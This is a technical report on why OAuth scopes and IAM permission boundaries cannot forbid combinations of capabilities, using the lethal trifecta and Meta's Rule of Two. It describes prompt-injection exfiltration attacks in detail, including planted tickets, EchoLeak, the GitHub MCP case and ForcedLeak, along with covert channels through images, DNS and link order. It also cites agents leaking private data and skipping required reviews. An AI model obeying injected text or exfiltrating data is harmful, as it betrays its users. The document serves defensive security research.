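# Why OAuth scopes and permission boundaries cannot forbid combinations of capabilities

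## What do OAuth scopes and permission boundaries control?

OAuth is an open standard that lets a person give a program limited access to their account with another service without sharing their password. A permission boundary is an upper limit that an administrator sets on what a user or program in a cloud account can do. Both are forms of access control, which governs who may do what in a computer system, and they work in much the same way. When a program makes a request, a server checks it against a list of what that program may do, without considering what the program did earlier.

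This is enough for most purposes, but not when a harm takes several actions together. Reading private files does no damage by itself, and neither does sending mail, but a program that does both can mail the files to a stranger. Software agents built on language models have made this old problem pressing, because text written by a stranger can steer them. To prevent such harms, one would want a *combination rule*, which forbids using certain capabilities together in one stretch of activity even though each is fine alone.

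In this report, a *capability* is the ability to perform one kind of action, such as reading files or sending mail. Operating-system researchers use the word for an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it, roughly like an open file handle on Unix. That kind of reference is called an *object capability* here.

### One OAuth grant, step by step

Before OAuth, a printing service that wanted a customer's pictures from a photo-sharing site needed the customer's password for that site. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard also known as RFC 6749, lists the problems with this. The printing service has to store the password, typically in clear text, and gains access to far more than the pictures. The customer can revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other service that uses it. OAuth replaces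 the password with an *access token*, a string that represents a limited grant of access.

Four parties take part. The customer is the *resource owner* and the printing service is the *client*. The *resource server* holds the pictures, and the *authorization server*, which the photo site runs or at least trusts, issues the tokens. In the most common form of the exchange:

1. The client sends the owner's browser to the authorization server, along with the client's identifier, the access it wants and an address to return to.
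2. The authorization server logs the owner in and shows a consent screen, which should set out who is asking, for what access and for how long. The owner agrees or refuses.
3. If the owner agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code that works once and should expire within ten minutes.
4. The client trades the code for an access token in a direct call to the authorization server, so the token never passes through the browser.
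5. The client attaches the token to each request it makes. Each time, the resource server must check that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the thing requested.

A *scope* is a string in that token which names a range of access, for instance `photos.read`. OAuth defines no such strings itself and leaves each authorization server to make up its own. A client that wants several of them lists them in any order with spaces between, and in Hardt's words "each string adds an additional access range to the requested scope." Adding is the only operation on offer. If *r*(*s*) is the set of requests that the string *s* opens up, then on the ordinary reading a token with the strings *s*₁ to *s*ₙ opens up the union

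*r*(*s*₁) ∪ *r*(*s*₂) ∪ … ∪ *r*(*s*ₙ).

The authorization server may grant less than the client asked for, but it still does so by choosing which scope strings to include. It must then tell the client what it granted.

*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft of the successor standard, keeps the sentence about adding word for word. It also describes how OAuth reduces the work of enforcing access policy. In older designs, every resource server evaluated the policy on every call, so operators had to keep copies of it in sync across all their servers or have the servers consult a central policy each time. Under OAuth, the authorization server evaluates the policy only when it creates a token. If the token itself records the access granted, the resource server then only has to validate the token.

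Two decisions made at different times govern an OAuth client. The owner and the authorization server decide what goes into the token before the client uses it. The resource server then makes a *per-request check*, which allows or refuses each request without regard to earlier ones. Hardt leaves the method of validation open, so a resource server could in principle log past requests and consult the log. But a list of scope strings does not specify what to look for in the log.

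### A ceiling on what policies can grant

Amazon Web Services (AWS) controls access to its customers' cloud accounts through Identity and Access Management (IAM). An administrator writes *policies*, documents that allow or deny specific actions, and attaches them to a user or to a role (an identity that a person or program can take on temporarily). A *permission boundary* is another policy attached to the same user or role. It grants no permissions itself. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* defines it as the maximum that the identity's own policies can grant.

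The effective permission is therefore what both the policy and the boundary allow, and an explicit deny in either one wins over any allow. Write *G* for the actions that the identity's policies allow, *B* for the actions that the boundary allows, and *D* for the actions that either explicitly denies. The identity can then perform

(*G* ∩ *B*) \ *D*,

that is, whatever lies in both *G* and *B* and not in *D*. AWS illustrates this with a user named Shirley. Her boundary allows everything in three services: storage, monitoring and virtual machines. Her only policy allows her to create new IAM users. The two sets have no member in common, so Shirley can do nothing at all until an administrator changes one of them.

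A longer example from AWS shows how boundaries are used. An administrator, María, wants a colleague, Zhang, to create user accounts, but those accounts must not have access to the company's logs or a certain production machine. She writes a boundary with those two denials and lets Zhang create users only if he attaches it to them. Zhang forgets to attach the boundary, and AWS refuses his request. He tries again with the boundary attached, and the request succeeds. María never has to review the individual policies Zhang assigns, because none of them can give a user access beyond the boundary.

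The formula has an exception for policies that an administrator attaches to a resource, such as a stored password, to name who may use it. Within one account, such a policy can give a user access that the boundary doesn't mention, but not access that the boundary explicitly denies. AWS has other ceilings, including one for a whole account and one for a single temporary session, and these combine with an identity's policies by the same intersection.

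Both tools serve the principle of *least privilege* well, which is to give each program only the permissions its job needs, so that a fault or a theft does as little harm as possible. A client that only displays pictures can ask for read access, so a thief who steals its token cannot delete anything, and the token soon expires. Hardt and colleagues intend tokens to carry fewer privileges than the person who grants them has. Permission boundaries serve a similar purpose inside a company. AWS writes on its security blog that their main use is to limit the roles that developers create. In all these cases, an administrator lowers the risk by removing permissions, which is good practice whenever the job doesn't need all of them.

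### Agents, MCP and prompt injection

A large language model is a program, trained on a lot of text, that takes in text and produces more. An *AI agent* is a language model equipped with *tools*, which are functions, such as a file search or a mail program, that the surrounding software runs at the model's request. According to IBM's *What is Model Context Protocol (MCP)?*, the model picks the tool that suits the task and bases its conclusions on what the tool returns. The *context window* is the text that a model can take into account at one time. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the contents of every file or web page that a tool brings back.

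Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* gives the motive: each new data source had needed its own custom connection. MCP is now common infrastructure, with close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits by the count in Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of that July's release. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application that the user runs is the *host*. The host opens a separate client for each *server*, and each server offers some tools or data, such as a folder of files or a database. The design keeps servers from reading the whole conversation or looking into one another, and the full history stays with the host. (The specification also uses "capability" for a protocol feature that a client or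 server supports, which is neither of the two meanings above.)

Authorization in MCP is optional, and for remote servers it follows OAuth. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines the MCP server as an OAuth resource server. The client must send a token with every request, and the server must refuse any token that was not meant for it. If a token lacks a scope that an operation needs, the server should return an error that names the missing scope. The client can then request a new token that covers both the scopes it had already requested and those named in the error. An agent will go through this step fairly often and may accumulate several scopes as it works. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that agent tasks may span several systems, run for a long time and require additional privileges as new information arrives.

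The July release of the Model Context Protocol also removed sessions. By default, each request is now handled independently, so any copy of a server can answer it without shared storage. The change was intended to improve reliability and scalability. A server that needs to keep information between calls can still issue an explicit handle for the model to pass back.

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone hides instructions in content an agent will read, such as a web page, email or comment, so that the model carries them out. This is possible because everything in the context window reaches the model as text, and no firm line divides the text it should obey from the text it should only read. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only the ability to write somewhere it will read. *Untrusted content* is any text or data that someone other than the user or operator could have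 written, and it makes up much of what a useful agent reads.

The attack is already used in practice. In July 2026, Constantin (2026) counted in *AI agent security* four research teams that had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, including one through a browser assistant and another through poisoned memory. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were building tools for the attack a month later. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, a large cloud provider, had also been sending agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop.

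### An assistant with three scopes

Suppose a small software company sets up an assistant and grants it three scopes. With `files.read` it can read the company's private documents. With `tickets.read` it can read the company's public issue tracker, where anyone on the internet can post. With `mail.send` it can send mail to any address. The staff use it for three jobs, each of which takes two of the scopes:

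| Activity | `files.read` | `tickets.read` | `mail.send` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank new bug reports against internal design notes | yes | yes | no |
| Mail a customer a copy of their contract | yes | no | yes |
| Reply to the person who filed a ticket | no | yes | yes |
| Theft by a planted ticket | yes | yes | yes |

In the last row, a stranger files a ticket that describes a crash. Further down, the stranger adds a paragraph instructing AI assistants to diagnose the fault by opening the customer list and mailing it to an address given below. The next morning, an employee asks the assistant to rank the new reports.

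1. The assistant requests the new tickets. The token is valid and includes `tickets.read`, so the server returns them, planted paragraph and all.
2. The model takes the paragraph for an instruction and requests the customer list. The token includes `files.read`, so the server returns the list.
3. The model requests a mail to the stranger's address with the list in the body. The token includes `mail.send`, so the mail goes out.

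Every request was within the assistant's permissions. Nobody stole or forged a token, and the owner had approved three reasonable permissions on a consent screen before the ticket existed. A well-trained model may ignore the planted paragraph, but the authorization system would not block the email if the model tried to send it. Putting the files, the tracker and the mail behind three MCP servers with separate tokens doesn't help, because each server receives only one request, and its token permits that request.

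The theft needs all three scopes. Without `tickets.read` the stranger's text never reaches the model, without `files.read` there is nothing private to send, and without `mail.send` there is no way to send it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, named this kind of combination the "lethal trifecta". The company wants to allow any two of these scopes in one context, but never all three. A *context* here is a period of activity, such as one session with one employee, in which what the assistant reads can influence what it does later.

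Least privilege does little to help the company, because the assistant needs every scope on the list to do its work. Removing `mail.send`, or either of the other scopes, would prevent the theft but also stop the assistant from doing two of its three jobs. A finer scope that allowed mail only to company addresses would stop this stranger, but it would also stop the assistant from writing to customers. A permission boundary has the same problem. If the boundary allows all three actions, so does the intersection. If it leaves out sending mail, the assistant cannot send a customer a contract even in a session where it has not opened any tickets.

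## Which combinations of capabilities are dangerous?

Two published rules for AI agents restrict combinations of capabilities, as the software company's rule must. Willison published the lethal trifecta in June 2025, and Meta published the Agents Rule of Two that October. They differ in what they count and which harms they cover.

### The lethal trifecta

According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines

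- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, whether text or images, and
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

The attacker takes control of the agent through prompt injection and can then use its ability to read and send data. Willison distrusts products that filter out malicious text, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endlessly many ways. He considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. He advises users to avoid the combination altogether.

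External communication includes requesting web pages, because the address a tool requests can contain data that the site's owner can read in the server's log. Loading an image can send data in the same way, and so can a link if the user clicks it.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives letters to three properties that an agent can have:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
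- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's rule allows an agent at most two of these three within one session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start afresh with an empty context window, it must not run autonomously. A person or another reliable check must approve its actions. Meta proposes keeping the rule until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

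Meta's main addition is "change state". Willison's rule allows an agent that reads strangers' bug reports and can delete the production database, as long as no data can get out. The same agent breaks Meta's rule, because deleting a database changes state and the database is a sensitive system. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, agrees that his own rule covers only data theft and welcomes the wider version. Meta also specifies that the properties are counted over one session, and what to do when a job needs all three.

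Meta took the form of its rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. *The Rule Of 2*, in *Chromium Docs*, tells developers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. An unsafe language, such as C or C++, doesn't prevent memory errors. Willison (2025) dates the rule to 2019. A developer whose code has all three can rewrite it in a safer language, run it in a sandbox with few privileges, or prove cryptographically that the input comes from a trusted source. Chrome's security team generally won't approve new code that has all three, though it admits that some older code still does, including the browser's networking process on Windows.

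A reviewer can check whether a component follows Chromium's rule before the code ships, because the component's language and privileges are largely settled by then. An agent chooses its tools while it runs, and what it reads may change from hour to hour. Applying Meta's rule therefore requires restricting the agent in advance or tracking what it does.

Meta works through an example called Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, reads old mail for background and sends replies. A spam message could instruct it to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them. Meta describes three ways to stop this:

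| Properties kept | What Email-Bot may do | Where the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | The spam never enters the context window |
| A and C | Read anyone's mail and send freely, but without sensitive data or systems, as in a test environment | The agent has nothing worth stealing |
| A and B | Read everything, but send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft | The stolen text never reaches the attacker |

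All three versions have drawbacks. With B and C, Email-Bot can't handle mail from strangers, and a friend who forwards a stranger's message also forwards whatever the stranger hid in it. With A and C, it can't work on a real inbox, since the inbox is the private data. With A and B, it is the most useful, but someone has to read the drafts.

In the last version, Email-Bot still sends mail, but Meta counts it as lacking C because the sending is controlled. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant has A and B because it searches the web and holds the user's personal details. To control C, it asks a person to confirm every booking and opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned, not ones it composed itself. Meta treats the other properties the same way. A coding agent with B and C can change production systems, but a filter lets in only data from approved authors.

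An agent may also move from one pair to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with A and C and browses the internet. It then makes a one-way switch, gaining access to internal systems and losing the ability to communicate. The web pages are still in its context window, so it now has A and B. It can't safely get C back, because a page from the first half of the session could then make it send out what it read in the second half.

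Over the whole session this agent has had all three properties, which a literal count would forbid. The switch is safe against theft because nothing the agent sent before it saw the private data could contain that data. Meta describes the dangerous path as A, then B, then C, but for theft A and B can come in either order as long as both come before the sending. A file the agent opened an hour ago for a good reason is as exposed as one it opens on an attacker's instructions. Meta's example mentions only losing the ability to communicate, but by Meta's own definition of C, the agent would also have to lose the ability to change the internal systems. Otherwise, a malicious page could still have it delete records there.

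### One scope can play several roles

Both rules count roles that a capability can play in an attack, and OAuth scopes don't match those roles one to one. The software company's scopes happened to play one role each. Many others play more:

| Scope | Private data | Untrusted content | External communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| `files.read` | yes | if outsiders can add files | no |
| `tickets.read` | no | yes | no |
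| `mail.send` | no | no | yes |
| `mail.read` | yes | yes | no |
| `web.fetch` | no | yes | yes |
| `repos.write` (including read access) | yes | yes | yes |

An assistant with only `mail.read` and `web.fetch` has the full trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The inbox holds private messages, and anyone who knows the address can add to it. A web fetch brings in a stranger's text and can carry data out in the URL it requests. A single scope is enough if it grants read and write access to both public and private code repositories.

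Write *P*, *U* and *E* for the roles of private data, untrusted content and external communication, and ρ(*c*) for the set of roles that a capability *c* plays. A context that uses the capabilities *c*₁ to *c*ₙ then breaks Willison's rule when

ρ(*c*₁) ∪ … ∪ ρ(*c*ₙ) = {*P*, *U*, *E*}.

The number of scopes, *n*, doesn't matter. Someone also has to work out ρ, which a scope's name doesn't reveal. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval, which doesn't look like external communication. But Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that those messages could contain images from outside sites. When the user opened one, the mail program requested the image, and the request could carry a link that let an attacker download the user's files. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of domains, but the list included Anthropic's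 own service. The security firm PromptArmor showed that a planted instruction could make the agent upload files there to an attacker's account.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found few such overlaps within individual tools. The researchers collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers and sorted them into nearly the same three roles. A language model proposed labels from each tool's description, three reviewers corrected them, and the researchers then ran the candidates to see whether they worked. They confirmed that 1,062 tools had at least one role. Only 19 of those had more than one, and two had all three.

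The true overlap is probably larger, because Zhao and colleagues labeled tools by their main purpose, and an attacker can use a tool for anything it is able to do. Of the 487 tools that could bring in outside text, they counted only six as also able to send data out, although any tool that fetches an arbitrary address can do that. One of their test attacks used a Microsoft 365 server on which one mail-reading tool supplied the attacker's text and another supplied the private data. Still, by their count only two of the 1,360 servers had all three roles, so an agent will usually have all three only when a user connects it to several servers.

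### Leaks in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's mail, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how an outsider could steal from it by sending one email. The next time an employee asked about a related topic, Copilot would retrieve the email along with the company's documents. Copilot could leak data without a tool for sending it, because its answer could include an image whose address contained the stolen text, and the employee's browser requested the image automatically. Microsoft had restricted images to a list of approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on that list would fetch other addresses on request.

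The flaw exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation. Ravia, whose team at Aim Labs found the flaw, reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The team told Microsoft about it in January 2025, and the company finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of vulnerabilities.

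In the GitHub case, one server supplied all three roles. GitHub hosts software projects, and its official MCP server lets an agent work on a user's public and private repositories. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the attack on accounts set up for the purpose. The user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in a public repository, one of which contained planted instructions. The agent then read the user's private repositories and published the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. By default, the program asked for confirmation of each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow tool calls.

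Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not fix this in the server, since every tool had worked as intended. It recommended a rule on the agent's side that limits each session to one repository. A monitor compares each call with earlier ones and stops the agent if the repository has changed. This would have blocked the theft, but it also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories.

GitHub later added protections to the server. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that it would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. A salary is not that kind of secret, so the scan would probably have missed most of what leaked in the demonstration. In December, GitHub (2025) introduced a lockdown mode for public repositories and announced that the server would strip hidden text by default. In lockdown mode, the agent sees only content from collaborators with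 permission to change the code. This is Meta's configuration with B and C.

Salesforce, which makes software for storing companies' customer records, had to deal with the problem twice. Willison describes the ForcedLeak case of September 2025, in which the attacker's text came in through a public web form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent about the enquiry, the agent collected the email addresses of sales contacts and put them in the address of an image. Salesforce's list of approved image sources still included a domain whose registration had lapsed, so the researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

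A year later, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported a new set of flaws named SalesBleed. Prompt injection could again expose customer records, this time through DNS, which translates domain names into network addresses. Looking up a name sends it to a server that the domain's owner controls, so the name itself can carry data.

The Claude chat application is the clearest example of how a tool meant for reading can also send data. It remembers facts about the user, and it can fetch web pages. To prevent an attacker from making it request an address containing those facts, Anthropic allowed it to open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this restriction. The tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a site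 with a link for each letter, and the order in which Claude opened the links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

Apart from GitHub's lockdown mode, these repairs mostly blocked a route for sending data out. Willison considers external communication the easiest of the three roles to restrict without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached ordinary users in June 2026, also limits outgoing requests by fixed rules and does not remove injected text. But data can leave by many routes, and vendors keep finding that they missed one. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* documents how the workplace agent Rovo leaked internal tickets and documents despite an organisation-wide control on web search. On 5 December 2026, a year and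 a half after the EchoLeak patch, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more exfiltration methods against Copilot under the name ReLeak.

### How common the flaws are

Researchers staged most of these leaks themselves, so they show what an attacker could do and not how many agents are open to it. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, tested 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them. They looked for paths from a *source*, where data enters, to a *sink*, where it takes effect. Their program works in three steps:

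1. It searches the tools' code for dangerous operations that a tool's input can influence, such as running a command. From there it works backwards to find other tools whose output could supply that input.
2. It writes a request meant to make the agent call those tools in order, watches what the agent does, and revises the request until the agent follows the whole chain five times in a row.
3. It inserts a harmful input at the start of the chain and checks whether the dangerous operation takes effect. If the model refuses, the program disguises the input and tries again.

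The program found 365 vulnerabilities across 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool. A tester who examines each tool separately would miss those 302, for much the same reason that a per-request check does.

Wu and colleagues looked for harms other than data theft. Their sinks run commands or code, alter database queries, fill in templates or make requests to internal servers, so the results support Meta's inclusion of state changes more than they support Willison's trifecta. In 225 of the 365 cases the attacker was the user, for example someone trying to break into an agent that a company hosts. The other 140 came through outside content, so at most 140 are prompt injection in Willison's sense. The researchers also wrote the requests that led the agents down each path, and the harmful inputs took effect in only 18% of trials before the program disguised them.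 The study shows that nearly every application contains these paths, but not how often ordinary use would lead an agent along one.

### Harm from two, and no harm from three

Shortly after Meta published its rule, Willison objected that its diagram marked the overlap of A and C as "safe", even though an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without access to private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. One of the rule's authors accepted the point about the diagram, and Meta relabelled the overlap as "lower risk". The author explained that the rule sets a minimum for avoiding the worst results of prompt injection and doesn't make an agent safe. B was also meant to cover every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data, so an agent without B can write to and communicate with only systems that aren't sensitive.

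This answers the objection, but it changes how the rule works in practice. If every important system falls under B, a tool that can change such a system gives an agent both B and C. If the agent also takes in any untrusted input, it has all three and needs supervision. Only agents in a sandbox, or otherwise cut off from anything important, can have A and C without B. Most of the difficulty is then in deciding which systems are sensitive, and the rule gives little guidance on that.

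The other pairs can do harm too. An agent with A and B can't send anything, but injected text can still distort its answer, and the user may act on it. Meta lists misinformation of this kind among the lesser consequences that its rule doesn't prevent. An agent with B and C reads only trusted material but may still delete the wrong files. Meta also names spam, hallucination and excessive privileges as separate problems, and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user approves a warning without reading it. It describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. A commentary with the same title, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), raises the question of whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. This matters because an agent with a memory could store an attacker's instruction in one session and follow it in the next.

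An agent can also have all three properties without any harm resulting. Usually nobody is attacking it, and when someone is, the model may not comply. Zhao and colleagues assembled ten chains of three tools, one for each role, and tried to steal data through each chain ten times with approval prompts switched off. Nine of the ten chains leaked at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never leaked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a music catalogue, which was too odd a combination for the model to use as the attacker wanted. When the researchers ran one chain with several models, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75 attempts, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did.

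Newer models have done well in larger tests. Willison reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in Claude Code's auto mode, in which software screens the agent's actions. If those attempts were independent, the usual 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 3/720, or 0.4%. But they came from only 72 scenarios, and if repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same result, the limit is closer to 3/72, or 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those tested. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts any version of auto mode could stop a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package as part of a routine test.

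An attacker who can study a defence and keep trying is much harder to stop than a fixed set of test cases. According to Willison's summary, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tried adaptive attacks of this kind on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human contestants defeated all 12.

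Both combination rules assume that any untrusted text might take control of the model. They therefore stop many harmless sessions, including most of those in which the software company's assistant reads a ticket, opens a design note and writes to a customer. Whether the protection justifies blocking these sessions depends on how valuable the data is and how determined the attackers are. Better models will lower the risk, but that won't show that it is gone.

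## Why can a set of permissions not say "either, but not both"?

Suppose a company will let a program read files or send mail, but not do both. There are four possible grants: nothing, files, mail, or both. Granting nothing or only one capability blocks something the company wants to allow, and granting both allows the combination it wants to forbid. For the same reason, no grant can enforce the rule for the software company's assistant, which allows any two of three scopes but never all three.

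### Every grant has one largest combination

Write *G* for the set of capabilities that a token or policy grants.

1. The server checks each request on its own, so the assistant can use any capability in *G* at any time, whatever else it has used.
2. A context that uses a set *S* of capabilities therefore runs without a refusal exactly when *S* ⊆ *G*. The permitted combinations are the subsets of *G*, all of them.
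3. *G* is one of these subsets, and it contains every other. The permitted combinations have a single largest member.
4. Three scopes have eight subsets. The company's rule permits seven of them: the empty set, the three single scopes and the three pairs. No pair contains another pair, so the rule has three largest members.
5. A collection with one largest member cannot equal a collection with three. No *G* expresses the rule.

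The company can only choose which error to make:

| Scopes granted | Combinations permitted | Wanted combinations lost | Permits the theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | no |
| One | 2 | 5 | no |
| Two | 4 | 3 | no |
| All three | 8 | 0 | yes |

Granting two scopes is the best safe choice, but it allows only four of the seven combinations and one of the assistant's three jobs.

The proof also holds for finer scopes. If the mail service split `mail.send` into ten scopes by type of recipient, a grant would still allow every subset of the scopes it contains. A grant can forbid a combination only by leaving out one of the combination's members, which makes that member unavailable everywhere. So a grant can express a rule if and only if each of the rule's smallest forbidden combinations has one member. It can express "Never send mail", but not the company's rule, whose smallest forbidden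 combination has three members.

The six scopes tabulated earlier, some of which play several roles, show how this works with a longer list. If outsiders can't add files, there are five smallest forbidden combinations:

- `repos.write` by itself
- `mail.read` with `web.fetch`
- `mail.read` with `mail.send`
- `files.read` with `web.fetch`
- `files.read` with `tickets.read` and `mail.send`

Leaving `repos.write` out of a grant deals with that scope, but the other five scopes still have three largest safe combinations: one without access to private data, one without untrusted content and one without external communication.

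Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a more general version, in which capabilities can unlock further capabilities. A set of capabilities is safe if it cannot lead to a forbidden outcome. Every subset of a safe set is also safe, but combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. The smallest example has two capabilities and a harm that requires both. Spera concludes that checking the parts of a system one at a time cannot guarantee that the whole is safe.

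The paper acknowledges that the mathematical observation is old and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. It reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks had a step that needed several earlier capabilities at once. Such dependencies are evidently common in ordinary work, but the figure covers useful steps, not harms.

Deciding whether a given combination is a smallest unsafe one takes one safety test on the combination itself and one more with each member removed in turn. Spera's own algorithm does each test in linear time, so the paper's claim that this decision is coNP-complete, which would mean that no known method is fast on large systems, is almost certainly wrong. Listing every smallest unsafe combination can be slow, because there may be many. For the lethal trifecta, the list is easy to produce once someone has worked out which roles each scope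 plays.

Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, translates the framework into logical rules. In that notation, the company's rule is a single line:

has(`files.read`) ∧ has(`tickets.read`) ∧ has(`mail.send`) ⇒ forbidden.

A grant amounts to a list of rules, has(*x*) ⇒ forbidden, one for each capability *x* outside *G*. Each rule has only one condition, so a grant cannot forbid a combination, because that requires joining two conditions with "and".

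### Boundaries and second tokens

A permission boundary also cannot forbid two capabilities together while allowing each separately. If the boundary allows the set *B*, a combination *S* is permitted when *S* ⊆ *G* and *S* ⊆ *B*, or equivalently when *S* ⊆ *G* ∩ *B*. The permitted combinations are again all the subsets of one set, and the largest is *G* ∩ *B* itself. Adding further ceilings can only shrink that set. An explicit deny removes individual actions from the set, so it cannot forbid a pair while leaving both members allowed.

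Splitting the permissions between two tokens makes the problem worse. Suppose one token grants `files.read` and `mail.send`, and another grants only `tickets.read`. Each is harmless alone, but an agent that holds both can attach whichever token covers its current request. It can therefore use any subset of the union *G*₁ ∪ *G*₂, which here contains all three scopes. An MCP client that requests extra scopes as it works can accumulate the same union in one token. An authorization server could refuse to issue certain scopes together, but only if it could check which scopes the client already held.

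The company wants the agent to stay within *one* of three grants: {files, tickets}, {files, mail} or {tickets, mail}. Together, these pairs have seven distinct subsets, which are exactly the combinations the rule permits. But an agent that holds three tokens, one for each pair, can also use the eighth combination, all three capabilities together, because nothing makes it keep to the token it used first. Holding the agent to one pair requires a record of which capabilities it has already used.

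### The same request after two histories

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, prove the limit for requests that arrive one after another. Suppose two actions, *a* and *b*, are both on the list of allowed actions, and a rule permits either alone but not *a* followed by *b*. When the agent requests *b*, a check based only on the request and the list has the same input whether or not *a* has happened, so it must give the same answer. If it allows *b*, it permits the forbidden sequence, and if it denies *b*, it blocks the action even when *a* has not happened.

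For the assistant, *b* might be a request to mail a contract to a customer. In one session the assistant has opened only the contract. In another it has also read a ticket containing a planted instruction to send the contract. The address, body and token can be identical in both sessions. A check on the recipient would catch an unknown address, but not an attacker who is also a customer. The argument applies to any test of the request's contents, as long as the same request can follow either history.

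*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls a policy stateless if it depends only on information supplied with the request, such as the requester, the action and the resource. A stateless policy can cap a single money transfer but not the day's total, which requires a record of earlier transfers. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes role-based permissions and per-tool lists as having the same limitation. It adds that the resulting failures remain possible no matter how well the model resists injected instructions, because the permissions allow them.

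Zhu and Wang's main example is an agent that diagnoses a failed software deployment. It may select an unreviewed build, record a review, and send production traffic to the selected build. The rule is that production traffic must not reach an unreviewed build.

| | Safe run | Unsafe run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select the unreviewed build | Select the unreviewed build |
| 2 | Record a review | Send production traffic to it |
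| 3 | Send production traffic to it | |

Every step is on the list of allowed actions. The request to send traffic is the same in both runs, and only the steps before it differ.

To tell such runs apart, Zhu and Wang built a checker that sits outside the language model. Before the task starts, a person or a trusted service approves a contract that lists the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the resources the agent may access and any outstanding duties, such as the review. Whenever the agent changes its plan, it must submit the change in a structured form. The checker checks every way the new plan could continue against what the contract still allows, and it tests each action again just before it takes effect. When the agent in the example tries to replace its goal with "production responds" and drop the review, the checker rejects the new plan before any traffic moves.

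They tested the checker on 48 workflows, each in a harmless version and a version that drifts away from the approved task, and compared it with five simpler controls. All six let every harmless version finish. They differed on the 48 drifted versions:

| Control | Drifted versions accepted | Forbidden states reached |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed actions | 44 | 33 |
| List of actions and resources for the current goal | 39 | 33 |
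| Stated purpose for each step | 39 | 33 |
| Inspection of the final state | 11 | 33, all detected afterwards |
| Full history and planned continuation | 11 | 0 |
| Zhu and Wang's complete checker | 0 | 0 |

For combination rules, the important difference is between the first three rows and the fifth. Checking the whole sequence prevented all 33 forbidden states, while asking for the purpose of each step prevented none. The 11 drifted versions that the history check accepted had other faults. Five tried to use resources outside the task, five relied on out-of-date approvals, and one merged parallel plans without the required evidence.

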